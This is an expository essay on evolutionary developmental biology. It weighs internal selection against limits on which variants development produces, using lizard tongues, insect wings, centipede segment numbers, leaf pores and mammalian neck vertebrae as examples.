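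The tongue becomes stable only if the hump is steep. If a 1 mm error cut the capture rate from 80% to 30%, rather than to 75%, the balance would be at 5.98 mm in the desert and 5.9 mm in the forest, a difference few biologists would notice. Schwenk and Wagner's claim that a trait can be optimised for only one of its functions must mean roughly that performance of that function falls off quickly as the trait departs from its optimum. One could measure how quickly by filming lizards with slightly different tongues.

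### What lizards have turned out to do

The original account relied on a particular family tree. Meyers and Nishikawa (2000) describe the traditional division of lizards into iguanians, which have large fleshy tongues, and scleroglossans, whose tongues tend to be narrower and forked. With a few exceptions, scleroglossans catch prey with their jaws and use their tongues to sense chemicals. If these were the two main branches of the tree and their common ancestor fed with its tongue, then jaw feeding was the only departure from a very old configuration.

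Later studies have undermined both assumptions. *Venom Before Specialisation*, a 2026 review, reports that studies commonly recover a tree in which the closest relatives of the iguanians are the anguimorphs, which include monitor lizards, and the next closest are the snakes. The iguanians are thus one branch well inside the tree, and the scleroglossans are everything else in it.

*Ecological drivers of jaw morphological evolution in lepidosaurs* (2024) used such a tree to estimate how extinct ancestors fed. The study gives a 74% probability that the common ancestor of lizards and snakes seized prey with its jaws, a 26% probability that it used both jaws and tongue, and essentially no support for it using only its tongue. Iguanians are the only major group whose common ancestor probably fed with the tongue, with a probability of over 90%.

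These are estimates from a statistical model, and they leave a sizable one-in-four chance that the ancestor used both methods. Still, it now looks as if the iguanians acquired tongue feeding and the others never had a fully tongue-based system. The uniformity among living iguanians still needs an explanation, but the theory has lost its best example of a configuration that lasted until another structure took over its function.

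Hewes and Schwenk report in *A Comparative Study of Lingual Prey Capture in Iguanian and Scincid Lizards* that several lineages besides the iguanians independently evolved tongue feeding from ancestors that fed with their jaws. One is the blue-tongued skink *Tiliqua scincoides*. The researchers filmed this skink and several iguanians with high-speed cameras and compared their tongue tissues.

The skink also catches prey with its tongue, but it does so differently from iguanians. An iguanian typically touches its prey with a tiny area of tongue, whereas the skink spreads the front of its tongue over the prey, holds it there for longer and pulls back more slowly. The front of the skink's tongue lacks the glands that cover an iguanian's, but very large glands beneath the skink's tongue seem to supply extra mucus. The skink's tongue resembles those of jaw-feeding lizards in its microscopic structure.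 Hewes and Schwenk conclude that the skink makes up for a weak grip with a greater area of contact, a slower pull and more mucus, which preliminary staining suggests is also stickier.

This counts against a strict reading of the theory, on which a tongue-feeding lizard needs the whole iguanian set of traits. A lizard can evidently start with a poor version of that set and compensate in other ways. An iguanian might still be harmed by losing its glands, since it has neither the skink's large glands below the tongue nor its habit of spreading the tongue over the prey. The independent origins of tongue feeding would also allow a better test than a single origin would. If tongue feeding stabilises the system, the tongues of these lineages should have changed more slowly after the switch than those of their jaw-feeding relatives.

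Wagner and Schwenk's claim that ecology had nothing to do with the change is also doubtful. *Prey capture and prey processing behavior*, a chapter on lizard feeding, accepts the trade-off between using the tongue to catch prey and using it to sense chemicals, but links each use to a way of hunting. Lizards that sit and wait see their prey coming and grab it with the tongue. Lizards that search widely flick the tongue to help them find scattered prey. The chapter describes the link between wide foraging and the chemosensory tongue as certain.

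That suggests another explanation of the iguanian tongue. Most iguanians sit and wait for prey, in deserts and forests alike, so they may have the same use for a sticky tongue despite differences in climate and vegetation. Causation could also run the other way, since a lizard with a poor chemical sense has little choice but to wait for prey it can see. It is hard to tell these two explanations apart using family trees alone.

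Whether a poor grip on an insect is an internal failure is also debatable. Cao and colleagues define internal selection as differences in survival or reproduction that arise from interactions between an organism's own traits, rather than between a trait and the environment. A beetle is part of the environment, but if the tongue is sticky enough and the muscles are too weak to pull it back, the problem is how the parts fit together. Schwenk and Wagner's ranking condition avoids this question because it is met whenever the order of the variants stays the same and depends on their other traits. But it also includes some selection that most people would call external.

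### Menser's criticism

Menser, whose dissertation committee included Schwenk, welcomed internal selection as a major victory for biologists who, like him, explain evolution partly by the organisation of the body, because it required everyone else to consider how the parts of an organism fit together. But he complained that it had drawn attention away from the more basic question of why the available variants span one range and not another. Selection of any kind needs variants to act on, and internal selection does not explain their range.

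Menser takes digits as his example. Schwenk suggested in 2002 that land vertebrates have failed to evolve more than five digits probably because mutations that add digits do harm elsewhere in the body, much as Galis argued against Alberch. Menser replies that this assumes particular genes directly set the number of digits. In experiments on embryos, shutting down a ridge of tissue at the edge of the limb bud reduces the number of digits. A shortage of the cells that build the skeleton removes the parts that form last, which are the digits. Grafts of signalling tissue can add digits without any genetic change. In all these cases, the upper bones of the limb keep their order and position, and the number of digits never exceeds seven or eight. Menser attributes these regularities to how a limb forms.

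He is right about the upper limit. If no embryo ever starts to form a dozen digits on one foot, selection has no such embryos to remove. But Schwenk was explaining why species rarely have six digits, and six-digit animals do occur. The grafts support Schwenk's explanation, because they show that a limb can readily form an extra digit. Harmful side effects remain a reasonable explanation of why six-digit mutants have not become the norm, whether or not single genes control the number of digits.

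The iguanian tongue would look just as uniform if development never produced a narrow one. Schwenk and Wagner warned in 2001 that a pattern on a family tree is not by itself evidence for a particular process, and this applies to their own example. For internal selection to explain the uniformity, iguanians with narrower or less sticky tongues must occasionally hatch, and they must feed badly.

Menser also objects to Schwenk's treatment of physical laws. In 1995, Schwenk classed universal limits such as gravity as selection pressures because they are an unchanging part of every organism's surroundings. Menser points out that physics and chemistry also operate inside the embryo. The properties of calcium, for instance, affect how bone forms. The correction is fair because a physical law can keep a form from ever developing, as with the embryo too thick for oxygen to reach its middle, and in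 that case no selection has occurred.

### Does integration slow evolution?

*Functional integration* is the coordination of several structures in one task. On Schwenk and Wagner's account, it should slow evolution, since a change in one part tends to spoil the performance of the whole. Farina, Kane and Hernandez (2019) reviewed research on the question in *Multifunctional Structures and Multistructural Functions* and found examples for and against this prediction.

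The best-known supporting example is two families of fish, the cichlids and the wrasses. They have a second set of jaws in the throat, which took over processing food. The mouth jaws could then specialise in catching food, and the feeding equipment of both families became very diverse. Wagner and Schwenk had proposed this kind of release for the lizard tongue. The example implies that doing both jobs had constrained the evolution of the mouth jaws, but Farina and colleagues note that few studies have tested this directly.

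Some evidence suggests that integration can also promote change. Carp and their relatives have an extra upper jaw bone, the kinethmoid, which made new ways of feeding possible. Close integration during development may have helped this bone to originate. Schwenk and Wagner's trade-off could end a period of stability as well as cause one, if the demands of a second function became strong enough to pull a part away from its old role.

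Integration can help or hinder evolution, depending on the direction of selection. Suppose that the length and depth of a fish's jaw nearly always increase or decrease together. If selection favours long, deep jaws, the population has plenty of suitable variation and may evolve quickly to an extreme, but if it favours long, shallow jaws, there is hardly any suitable variation, and the same integration limits the population's evolution. *Integrated phenotypes* (2014), a review of the wider subject, likewise describes the relation between integration and the capacity to evolve as neither simple nor one-to-one.

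Farina and colleagues propose that evolutionary analyses treat having several functions as a trait itself. Researchers could then compare how fast a structure has changed in lineages where it does one job and in lineages where it does two. For the lizard tongue, they would measure both how well each species catches prey with its tongue and how well it tracks prey by smell, because species that feed with the tongue may still differ considerably in how much they use it to sense chemicals.

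## How can a limit on production be measured?

Iguanian lizards might all have broad tongues because narrow-tongued ones feed badly, or because development rarely makes a narrow tongue. To find out which, a biologist has to estimate production, *p(z)*, before selection has changed the proportions. Counting embryos is the direct way, but a rare form may not turn up in any sample of practical size. If *n* embryos include no example of a form, its true frequency could be as high as about 3/*n*, since a sample would miss a form that common about 5% of the time. If none of 3,000 embryos has a narrow tongue, the form could still arise in one embryo in a thousand, which is often enough for selection to act on it in a large population.

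Biologists therefore try to increase the supply of unusual forms, or to calculate it. They disturb embryos, breed from extreme parents or let mutations accumulate. For a few kinds of molecule, they can compute the form that each genotype produces.

### Disturbing development

In the 1980s, Alberch and Emily Gale disturbed the growth of amphibian feet, using a procedure described in *The logic of monsters*. They anaesthetised larvae of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and of the axolotl, a salamander. They then pierced the bud of the left hind limb in four places and covered it for 25 minutes with filter paper soaked in colchicine, which stops cells from dividing. The untreated right foot served as a control. They also repeated the operation without the drug to check that the piercing had not caused the results.

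In both species, about a third of the treated feet lost a whole toe. The frogs lost the first toe much more often than any other, and the axolotls lost only the fifth. These are the last toes to form in each species, so a foot that runs short of cells seems not to form its last toe. Wild frogs and salamanders that have lost toes show the same difference, which Alberch wanted to explain.

More than 90% of the animals survived the treatment, so deaths cannot easily explain the pattern. Suppose 100 axolotls were treated, ten died, and 30 of the survivors lost the fifth toe. Even if all ten dead animals would have lost some other toe, the fifth would still account for three quarters of the losses.

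Colchicine is a crude substitute for a mutation, but other treatments have similar effects. *Fgf* and *Hedgehog* are families of signalling proteins that help limbs grow. In *Fgf-signaling is compartmentalized within the mesenchyme and controls proliferation*, researchers blocked Fgf signalling in axolotls, which reduced cell division and caused the loss of toes on the side where the fifth forms. *Inhibition of Sonic Hedgehog Signaling Leads to Posterior Digit Loss* (2007) reports losses on the same side after a drug blocked Hedgehog signalling. The approach also works on other bones. In *Natural and experimental reduction of the avian fibula*, researchers cut tissue out of the limb buds of chicks, and the fibula shrank more than the other bone of the lower leg. Several features of the stunted legs matched those of birds whose fibulas have shrunk in evolution.

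These experiments estimate which toe goes missing if a limb short of cells loses one, but they provide little evidence of how often development produces a four-toed foot. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller point out that mutations affecting how cells divide, stick together or move could all change the number of cells and so produce the same foot. Nobody knows how common such mutations are.

The second question is closer to the one that interests Frietson Galis. In *Why Five Fingers*, Galis, van Alphen and Metz start from the observation that four-limbed animals have often lost digits in evolution but have never reversed the reduction of a limb. According to Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, the three also hold that digits disappear because the embryo destroys a rudiment that has already formed. This destruction is part of how development produces the foot, since the embryo survives and grows up with fewer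 toes, though it resembles selection in that something forms and is then eliminated. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller add that a rudiment may stop growing because too few cells divide in the last digits to form, in which case Alberch's rule would still predict which toe disappears.

### Breeding in an unusual direction

A breeder who chooses the parents of every generation can test whether a population has heritable variation in a particular direction. If the population evolves in that direction, the variation was there, and a generative constraint can't explain why wild populations have not evolved the same way.

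In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) studied the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, which has a row of eyespots along the edges of its wings. Each eyespot has a white centre inside a black ring and a gold ring. A butterfly with one large eyespot tends to have other large ones, and one with a blacker or more golden eyespot tends to have others like it. The researchers picked two eyespots and selected for changes in the same direction, such as both becoming larger, or in opposite directions, such as one becoming blacker and the other more golden. They bred two populations per combination for ten generations.

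Eyespot size and colour both responded to selection when the two eyespots had to change in the same direction. Size moved about four to six standard deviations away from the unselected butterflies, and colour two to three. When the eyespots had to change in opposite directions, only size responded well. Selection on size soon produced combinations of large and small eyespots that the starting population had not contained, but selection on colour produced no new combinations.

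| Rate of response | Both eyespots selected in the same direction | Eyespots selected in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

A rate of 0.3 means that if the chosen parents are one unit above the population's average, their offspring are 0.3 units above it. On average, colour responded about six times as fast when both eyespots changed together.

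Allen and colleagues explain the difference by how an eyespot forms. Cells at its centre release a signal that spreads outwards. The strength of the signal largely determines the eyespot's size, and each centre can change independently of the others. The surrounding cells become black or gold depending on how much signal reaches them. The thresholds seem to be the same across a large part of the wing, so a change in the threshold for black would alter several eyespots at once.

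Evidence for this shared threshold came from the eyespots that form when a pupa's wing is damaged at a point that normally has none. These eyespots differed in colour between butterflies from the golden and black populations, although nobody had selected for the colour of that part of the wing.

Butterflies with mismatched colours occurred before selection began. Allen and colleagues suggest that chance disturbances in individual wings caused much of this mismatch, so offspring did not inherit it. If so, a biologist who used the range of forms in the population to predict what it could evolve would have been wrong about colour.

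The researchers stress that size and colour began with similar correlations between eyespots. This is less of a puzzle than it seems. Let *r*ₚ be the correlation between the two eyespots as measured, and *r*_G the correlation between the heritable parts of the measurements. If both eyespots are equally heritable, standard theory gives the rate of response in opposite directions, relative to the rate in the same direction, as

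(1 − *r*_G)(1 + *r*ₚ) ÷ [(1 + *r*_G)(1 − *r*ₚ)]

For size, *r*_G was 0.58 and *r*ₚ was 0.52, so the expected ratio is 0.84, close to the 0.96 given by the average rates in the experiment. For colour, *r*_G was 0.68 and *r*ₚ was 0.42, so the expected ratio is 0.47, but the experiment gave only 0.17. However, the estimate of *r*_G for colour had a standard error of 0.15, and a true value of 0.87 would give a ratio of 0.17. The heritable link between the colours of the eyespots may simply have been stronger than estimated, and a shared threshold could explain why.

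A failure to respond is still weaker evidence than a response. Breeders choose among adults, so colour would also have failed to respond if the genes for mismatched eyespots killed caterpillars. That seems unlikely for a colour threshold, but the lack of response alone doesn't rule it out. The comparison also involves different wing surfaces, because the researchers selected for size on the upper side of the forewing and for colour on the underside of the hindwing.

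Breeders can also learn from what happens after they stop selecting. In *Complex constraints on allometry revealed by artificial selection on the wing of Drosophila melanogaster* (2015), Bolstad and colleagues studied a relationship between wing size and shape that is nearly the same in 111 species of fruit flies and their relatives. Twenty-six generations of artificial selection moved it to the edge of the range found among those species, although its uniformity had made it look like a good candidate for a generative constraint. It quickly moved back once artificial selection stopped. The researchers proposed that internal selection had reversed the change because the genes responsible had harmful effects on other traits. If so, development could produce the unusual relationship, but the flies that had it were harmed in other parts of the body.

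### Collecting mutations

Researchers in the 1980s created thousands of mutant fruit flies and looked for changes in the number, orientation and identity of their segments. Andreas Wagner notes in *Genotype networks shed light on evolutionary constraints* that they found only a few types of change. For example, some embryos lacked several neighbouring segments, and others lacked every second one.

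A search like this can prove that development can produce a form. Zebrafish with a single central eye appear among laboratory mutants but die, so their absence in nature is a selective constraint. The small number of types among the segment mutants is harder to interpret. Andreas Wagner lists several possible causes, including the genes involved, the way molecules spread through the embryo, and past selection for a constant number of segments. He thinks causes are usually entangled in this way.

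*Mutation accumulation* gives a more even picture of what ordinary mutations do. A biologist starts many lines from one inbred stock and breeds each from very few parents, often a single brother and sister, in every generation. With so few parents, mutations persist or disappear largely by chance, so all but the most harmful can build up. After dozens of generations, the differences between the lines show which changes mutation produces often and which it produces rarely.

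The method still estimates production only after the harshest selection has acted. A mutation that kills every embryo or makes every adult sterile can't become established in a line, however often it occurs, so the variants it produces aren't counted.

Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) used such lines in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, drawing on measurements of more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and related species. Vein positions can shift in many directions, and the researchers compared how much mutation varied the wing in each direction with how fast species had diverged in that direction. They found a strong relationship, with species evolving fastest in the directions where mutation produced a lot of variation.

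This is what one would expect if the supply of mutations limited evolution, but evolution has been too slow for that explanation. If mutation adds one thousandth of a trait's variance among individuals in each generation, the variance between lineages that evolve by chance alone grows by about twice that amount per generation. After a million generations it would be 2,000 times the variance among individuals, and a typical species would lie about 45 standard deviations from where it started. Fly wings have changed far less than calculations like this allow, so the supply of mutations can't be what has kept them so similar.

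Hansen and Houle had already pointed out in *Evolvability, Stabilizing Selection, and the Problem of Stasis* that fruit flies have nearly the same wing shape, once one allows for size, even though they live in rainforests and deserts and have diversified for at least 50 million years. Yet when Kenneth Weber selected for seven arbitrary measures of wing shape in the laboratory, he obtained changes of up to 20 standard deviations. Hansen and Houle found the usual explanation for the similarity, that selection keeps the wing at its best shape, unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain why the same shape should be best for so many species that live so differently.

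### Why a match does not prove a constraint

A limited supply of useful mutations might still hold evolution back if nearly all the mutations in these experiments had harmful side effects elsewhere in the body that made them useless for evolution. Houle and colleagues found this implausible, because the harmful mutations would need to have the same pattern of effects on the wing as the rare useful ones.

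Rohner and Berger (2023) measured production differently in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, by comparing a fly's left and right wings. The two wings have the same genes and grow in almost the same conditions, so small differences between them come mostly from accidents of development. In *Sepsis punctum*, a small fly that breeds in dung, these accidents changed wing shape mainly in the directions in which species had diverged. The method needs no mutations, so the match is hard to attribute to a peculiarity of the mutation accumulation lines.

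The more recent *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* extended the comparison to more than 900 kinds of fly and 185 million years of evolution, and the match held. It also tested the idea of harmful side effects, by measuring wing shape and fitness in 71 genetic lines of *Sepsis punctum*. If most variation in wing shape came with hidden costs, lines with unusual wings should have been less fit, but the study found no such relationship. (Laboratory flies don't have to escape predators or fly far to find food, so some costs may have gone unnoticed.)

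The study's preferred explanation is that selection shaped both the variation and the divergence. If large flies do best with narrow wings and small flies with broad ones, species that change in size will spread out along a line from small and broad to large and narrow. Selection within each species can also link size and shape in development, as it linked the legs of the hypothetical mammal described earlier, until most mutations change the wing along the same line.

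A biologist who compared mutation with divergence in these flies would find a close match. But the species might have diverged in the same way even if mutation had been unbiased, because selection would have removed the badly proportioned flies. The match would therefore show that production is biased, but not that the bias directed evolution. Showing that would require a case where mutation bias and selection would have different effects, such as a direction that selection strongly favours but mutation rarely supplies.

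### Computing every outcome

Simulations can separate limits on production from the effects of selection, because the programmer sets fitness independently of production. Researchers need a system in which they can work out the phenotype from the genotype. Andreas Wagner recommends molecules, circuits of genes that regulate one another, and networks of chemical reactions in cells. Each has a process analogous to development, such as protein folding, but is much simpler than an embryo. Researchers still have to sample the possible genotypes because there are so many. For example, over 5,000 reactions are known, and each can be present or absent, so there are more than 2 to the power of 5,000 possible networks.

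Short RNAs are more manageable. In the simulations described earlier, from *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis used RNAs of 20 letters. With four possible letters at each position, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, which fold into roughly 11,000 shapes. Because a computer can predict the folds, the researchers knew how readily mutation produced each shape before they gave any shape an advantage. When a fitter shape failed to spread, they therefore knew it was because mutation produced it less often. In a wild population, they could not have ruled out some unseen disadvantage.

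Production in these systems also depends on which sequences a population currently has. Andreas Wagner describes large networks of sequences that share a shape and are connected by single mutations. Sequences in different parts of a network can mutate into different new shapes in one step. A population can drift along the network without changing shape and arrive where a previously unreachable shape is one mutation away. So a measured value of *p(z)* may not hold after the population has drifted.

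Dingle and colleagues (2022) compared the computed map with nature in *Phenotype bias determines how natural RNA structures occupy the morphospace of all possible shapes*. They took RNAs from a large database of natural molecules that do not code for proteins, grouped them by general shape, and counted how often each shape occurred. They then folded random sequences and did the same count. Only shapes common among the random sequences appeared in nature, and a surprisingly small random sample included all the natural shapes. A shape's frequency among the random sequences also predicted its frequency in nature well.

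Natural RNAs do jobs in cells, so selection has certainly acted on them, but the result suggests that it acted mostly among sequences whose shapes were easy to find. Selection could have affected details that the general shapes leave out, such as the letters in a particular loop. The comparison also relies heavily on predicted folds, and an error in the prediction method could affect natural and random sequences alike. Even so, this is about the clearest evidence that production alone can explain which forms are common and which are missing.

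No one can do the same for a lizard's tongue. The nearest equivalent for an organ may be the model of mammalian teeth that Nuño de la Rosa and Müller mention, which simulates how genes and cells interact as a tooth forms. Such a model shows which teeth its rules can produce, and researchers have to check those rules against real embryos.

### The missing even numbers of centipedes

Adult centipedes have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, depending on the species, and the number of pairs is almost always odd. It is hard to think of an environment in which a centipede would do well with 47 or 49 pairs but badly with 48. In *The pattern of variation in centipede segment number as an example of developmental constraint in evolution* (1999), Wallace Arthur and Malcolm Farrow concluded that development does not produce even numbers of pairs for selection to act on.

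Most of the thousands of living centipede species inherited their odd number of leg pairs from an ancestor, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The long, thin soil centipedes are more informative because their numbers differ between related species and often within a species. Each change in number could have produced an even one. If odd and even results were equally likely, ten changes in a row would all produce odd numbers only about once in a thousand times.

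Even numbers of leg pairs do not seem to be harmful in themselves. Many stone centipedes, which have 15 pairs as adults, go through young stages with 8, 10 and 12 pairs, and they walk and hunt well. External selection is therefore an unlikely explanation, but internal selection is harder to exclude. Perhaps an embryo can end up with an even number only if segment formation goes badly wrong, and it then dies from that damage rather than from the number of its legs.

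In 1999, Chris Kettle found a centipede with 48 pairs of legs. This specimen shows that development can produce an even number of pairs, and that such an animal can live long enough to be collected. But it doesn't show whether such animals are scarce because development rarely produces them or because most of them die early.

Evidence from embryos of the coastal centipede *Strigamia maritima* supports the generative explanation. Chipman, Arthur and Akam (2004), in *A double segment periodicity underlies segment generation in centipede development*, found that a gene involved in making segments is active in stripes two segments apart. An embryo that adds segments two at a time can go from 47 to 49 without forming a body with 48. This would explain the pattern without any deaths, provided the embryo starts from a fixed number and never stops halfway through a pair.

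Much larger jumps may be possible. *Scolopendropsis duplicata*, a Brazilian species described in 2008, has 39 or 43 pairs of legs, while its closest known relative has 21 or 23. Doubling the relative's numbers and subtracting three gives 39 and 43. No species with numbers in between is known from that group, so a single change in development may have almost doubled the number of segments, and the number of leg pairs was still odd.

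### Pores on two sides of a leaf

Plants take in carbon dioxide and lose water through *stomata*, microscopic pores in their leaves. Species with larger pores tend to have fewer of them. Muir, Conesa and colleagues (2023), in *How Important Are Functional and Developmental Constraints on Phenotypic Evolution*, considered two explanations that do not involve selection. One is that a leaf has no room for many large pores. (They call this a functional constraint, but in Richardson and Chipman's scheme a form that geometry rules out would count as a physical constraint, which is generative.) The other is that the pores and the cells between them grow from the same parent cells, so if the parent cells become larger, the pores become larger and further apart.

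Muir and colleagues tested these explanations using leaves that have pores on both surfaces. They reasoned that packing and cell growth work the same way on both surfaces, but that selection may differ because the upper surface usually gets more light and may be more exposed to disease. If packing and cell growth are sufficient explanations, the pores on the two surfaces should evolve in the same way. They collected published measurements, identified 236 pairs of related species, and calculated how much the length and density of the pores had diverged on each surface within each pair.

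| | Pore length | Pore density |
|---|---|---|
| Slope relating divergence on the two surfaces (1 if they change in proportion) | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| Share of the variation on one surface that the other accounts for | 76% | 11% |

Pore length evolved almost together on the two leaf surfaces, but pore density did not. Density also varied more on the upper surface, where some species had small, sparse pores, a combination not found on the underside. Packing can't explain why this combination is rare, since small, sparse pores leave room to spare. Packing did seem to matter on crowded leaves, where species diverged less. But as pores took up more of the space, divergence in density fell more steeply on the upper surface than on the lower one, which would not be expected if both had the same packing limit.

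Muir and colleagues conclude that selection against poorly functioning combinations plays a major part. For example, a leaf with few, small pores may not take in enough carbon dioxide. They recognise that development could still make some combinations rarer without ruling them out, and may matter more in some groups of plants than in others. They are also cautious about the close match in length, because it has an alternative explanation. Large and small pores shut at different speeds, and selection may favour pores that shut at the same time throughout the leaf.

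The argument assumes that development limits both surfaces in the same way, and the evidence on that is mixed. Muir and colleagues cite reviews which conclude that plants control pores separately on each surface. Crosses in poplars, rice, tomatoes and cabbages have also typically shown that pore densities on the two sides are partly independent, in several cases because some genes affect only one side. Pore density on one surface can therefore evolve without a change on the other. But the underside might also have its own limits on production, and might seldom make small, sparse pores even though the upper side does. Breeding plants for such pores on the underside would show whether development can readily make them there, and growing these plants beside ordinary ones would show whether they do worse.

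## Why are disruptive variants eliminated, and how often does it happen?

Many of the forms that development produces die as embryos, often before they could meet a predator or compete for food. Breeding experiments and simulations can show that development produces a form, but they don't explain why so many die this early.

### Parts that many others depend on

Rupert Riedl explained the elimination of disruptive variants by *burden*, the number of later features that depend on a given feature. The notochord, for example, has a heavy burden, while a fingernail has hardly any. A mutation tends to do more damage when it alters a feature with a heavier burden. In *Translating Riedl*, Nuño de la Rosa describes burden as one of several concepts that Riedl proposed decades before evolutionary biologists recognised the problems they addressed.

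The American philosopher William Wimsatt had a similar idea, which he called *generative entrenchment*. A feature is entrenched if many others depend on it, either because it forms early or because many processes use it. "Generative" refers to the feature's role in generating later ones, which is confusing here because entrenchment is a selective constraint. Mutations may alter an entrenched feature as often as any other, but the altered embryos usually do badly.

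Suppose an early tissue sends signals to eight structures, six of which each give rise to two later parts. Suppose also that when a feature changes, each feature that depends on it, directly or indirectly, has an independent 90% chance of developing normally.

| Feature that changes | Features that depend on it | Chance that they all develop normally |
|---|---|---|
| The early tissue | 20 (eight structures and 12 later parts) | 12% |
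| One of the six structures | 2 | 81% |
| One of the 12 later parts | 0 | 100% |

The number of dependents alone doesn't determine how hard a feature is to change. The chance that each one develops normally also matters. If that chance were 99% for each of the 20, the early tissue could change without harm 82% of the time, about as often as a structure with two dependents in the table. The result also depends on the assumption that the dependents are affected independently. If one missing signal disrupted either all 20 features or none, the chance of avoiding harm would be 90%.

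Unlike Schwenk and Wagner's keystone characters, burden doesn't require a trade-off. A feature with a single function can have a heavy burden, and a change that would improve that function may still kill the embryo.

### Seven neck vertebrae

The best-studied example is the mammalian neck. A giraffe has seven very long neck vertebrae and a mouse has seven tiny ones, whereas a swan has more than 20. Seven is unlikely to be the most useful number for every mammal. A giraffe, for example, would probably benefit from more. Galis (2023), in *Evolvability of body plans*, points out that a giraffe's neck is stiff, heavy to lift and too short to reach the ground unless the animal spreads its front legs, which makes it easier for lions to attack while it drinks.

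The most common departure from seven neck vertebrae is a *neck rib*, a rib on the seventh. Ribs normally begin on the next vertebra down, the first of the chest, so a neck rib makes the seventh vertebra more like a chest vertebra, which is in effect a step towards having six neck vertebrae.

*Why do almost all mammals have seven cervical vertebrae?* (Galis, 1999) proposed that selection acts against changes in this number because of the problems that accompany them. Neck ribs tend to occur with stillbirth, nerve problems and certain childhood cancers. Galis suspected that the link was the *Hox* genes, which include the fly's Bithorax genes, because they help give each vertebra its identity and also affect how cells multiply.

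According to *Vertebral variation, Hox genes, development, and cancer* (2006), a biologist's summary of Galis's argument, about 0.2% of people have neck ribs, and they develop cancer 125 times as often as the general population. The second figure can only apply to rare childhood cancers, because cancer as a whole is far too common to become 125 times more frequent. Even with this increase, most people with neck ribs would survive. If a cancer normally affects one child in 2,000, a 125-fold increase raises the risk to about 6%.

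Galis, Van Dooren and colleagues (2006), in *Extreme selection in humans against homeotic transformations of cervical vertebrae*, looked for a larger effect before birth. They studied X-rays of 598 fetuses and infants that died between 1992 and 1999 and were autopsied at an Amsterdam hospital. The fetuses were more than 14 weeks old, since neck ribs don't show up reliably before then, and the infants were under a year old. At least two people read each X-ray without seeing the autopsy report. The researchers excluded 30 fetuses whose bones had not hardened enough and 44 other cases in which they could not tell whether there was a neck rib. For comparison, they used published surveys of adult X-rays and skeletons.

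They did the same for the last pair of chest ribs, the twelfth, which are sometimes small or missing.

| | Neck rib | Small or missing twelfth rib |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dead fetuses and infants | 54.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of adults | 1.1% in the survey with the highest rate | 3.0% |
| Die before their first birthday | At least 83% | At most 40% |
| Survival to that age, relative to those without the change | At most 19% | At least 73% |

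The last two rows use the ends of the confidence ranges that make the two changes look most alike. For neck ribs, this means assuming that 50.5% of the dead and 2% of the survivors have them. The researchers also assumed that 15% of recognised pregnancies end in death before birth and that 1% of babies die in their first year. At those rates, 1,000 recognised pregnancies lead to 150 deaths before birth and eight or nine in infancy. About 76 of those who die before birth will have neck ribs, as will four of those who die as infants and 17 of the survivors. In total, 97 have neck ribs, and 80 of them die.

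The central estimates of 54.8% and 1.1% imply that about 90% die. The largest survey of adults, which covered more than four million X-rays, found neck ribs in only 0.21%. Using that figure raises the share to 98%.

If these estimates are roughly right, a generative constraint cannot explain why adults with neck ribs are rare, since it would make neck ribs rare among fetuses too. Production, *p(z)*, is almost 10% in the cautious calculation, and survival, *s(z)*, is only 17%.

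### How far the figures can be trusted

The calculation treats the autopsied fetuses as typical of all those that die before birth, but they may not be. Two thirds of the dead fetuses and infants had a major abnormality, and doctors may be more likely to request an autopsy when they see one. Most miscarriages also happen before 14 weeks, so the calculation applies a figure from later deaths to many earlier ones that nobody X-rayed.

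A stricter calculation would start at 14 weeks. Suppose that of 1,000 fetuses alive at that age, 20 die before birth and another ten die in their first year. If 54.8% of these 30 have neck ribs, along with 1.1% of the survivors, then about 27 of the 1,000 have neck ribs and 16 of those die. That is a death rate of about 60%, compared with 1.4% for the others. Selection is still very strong, but the estimate of how often neck ribs are produced falls from nearly 10% to under 3%.

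Another possibility is that many healthy fetuses have neck ribs that later fuse with the vertebra. Galis and colleagues argue against this because neck ribs were as common in the infants who had died as in the fetuses, and because only 0.5% of 25,949 healthy girls in a survey had one. This is good evidence against a gradual loss during childhood, but weaker evidence about what happens before birth, because sick fetuses might lose the ribs more slowly than healthy ones and there were no good records of how often healthy fetuses have them. Scanning living fetuses and checking each child after birth would answer the question directly.

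A variant's frequency can differ between dead fetuses and living adults because of what an X-ray detects at each age, as well as because of selection. For example, ribs on the first vertebra below the chest occurred in 1.3% of the dead and 8.8% of adults. Galis and colleagues suggest that these ribs harden late, so fetal X-rays may miss some of them. Otherwise, the figures would imply that such a rib protects a fetus from death.

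### What kills the fetuses

A neck rib is fairly harmless in itself. It can press on nerves and arteries, but this usually causes trouble only in adults. The deaths associated with neck ribs seem to come from other abnormalities that arise with them. Among fetuses and infants with several abnormalities, at least one of them major, 63.6% had neck ribs. *Evo-devo of the human vertebral column*, a later study of 1,389 dead fetuses and infants, also found neck ribs in a majority. The more abnormal the arrangement of the vertebrae, the more numerous and severe the other malformations tended to be.

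Galis's group explains the connection by timing. An embryo establishes its number of neck vertebrae while its head-to-tail, back-to-belly and left-to-right axes are forming and its cells are dividing and migrating. These processes influence one another. When researchers grafted vertebra-forming tissue to a different position along an embryo's body, the neighbouring nervous tissue and limbs developed differently. A mutation that disturbs one process at this stage is therefore likely to disturb several. Biologists call such multiple effects *pleiotropy*.

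The embryo establishes the number of chest vertebrae later than the number of neck vertebrae, when its parts develop more independently. Small or missing twelfth ribs showed no significant association with other abnormalities, and the number of chest vertebrae varies much more among mammals. We would expect this from Riedl's idea of burden.

Not all of these fetuses were variants in the evolutionary sense, however, because an extra chromosome or exposure to a harmful substance can cause neck ribs, and neither necessarily runs in families. Heritable changes in the number of neck vertebrae must therefore arise less often than the frequency of neck ribs suggests. They probably do occur, since neck ribs were present in about two thirds of the 24 cases with a known single-gene disorder, a similar proportion to that in the 54 cases with a missing or extra chromosome or set of chromosomes.

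The evidence is weaker for changes towards eight neck vertebrae, which would show up as a small or missing first chest rib. Only 2.1% of the dead had a small one, compared with 0.5% of adults, and none had a missing one. Galis and colleagues say that fetuses with this change may usually die before 14 weeks, or that the change may seldom arise. Giraffes would need a change in this direction to have a more flexible neck, so a generative constraint may still help to explain why they have seven neck vertebrae.

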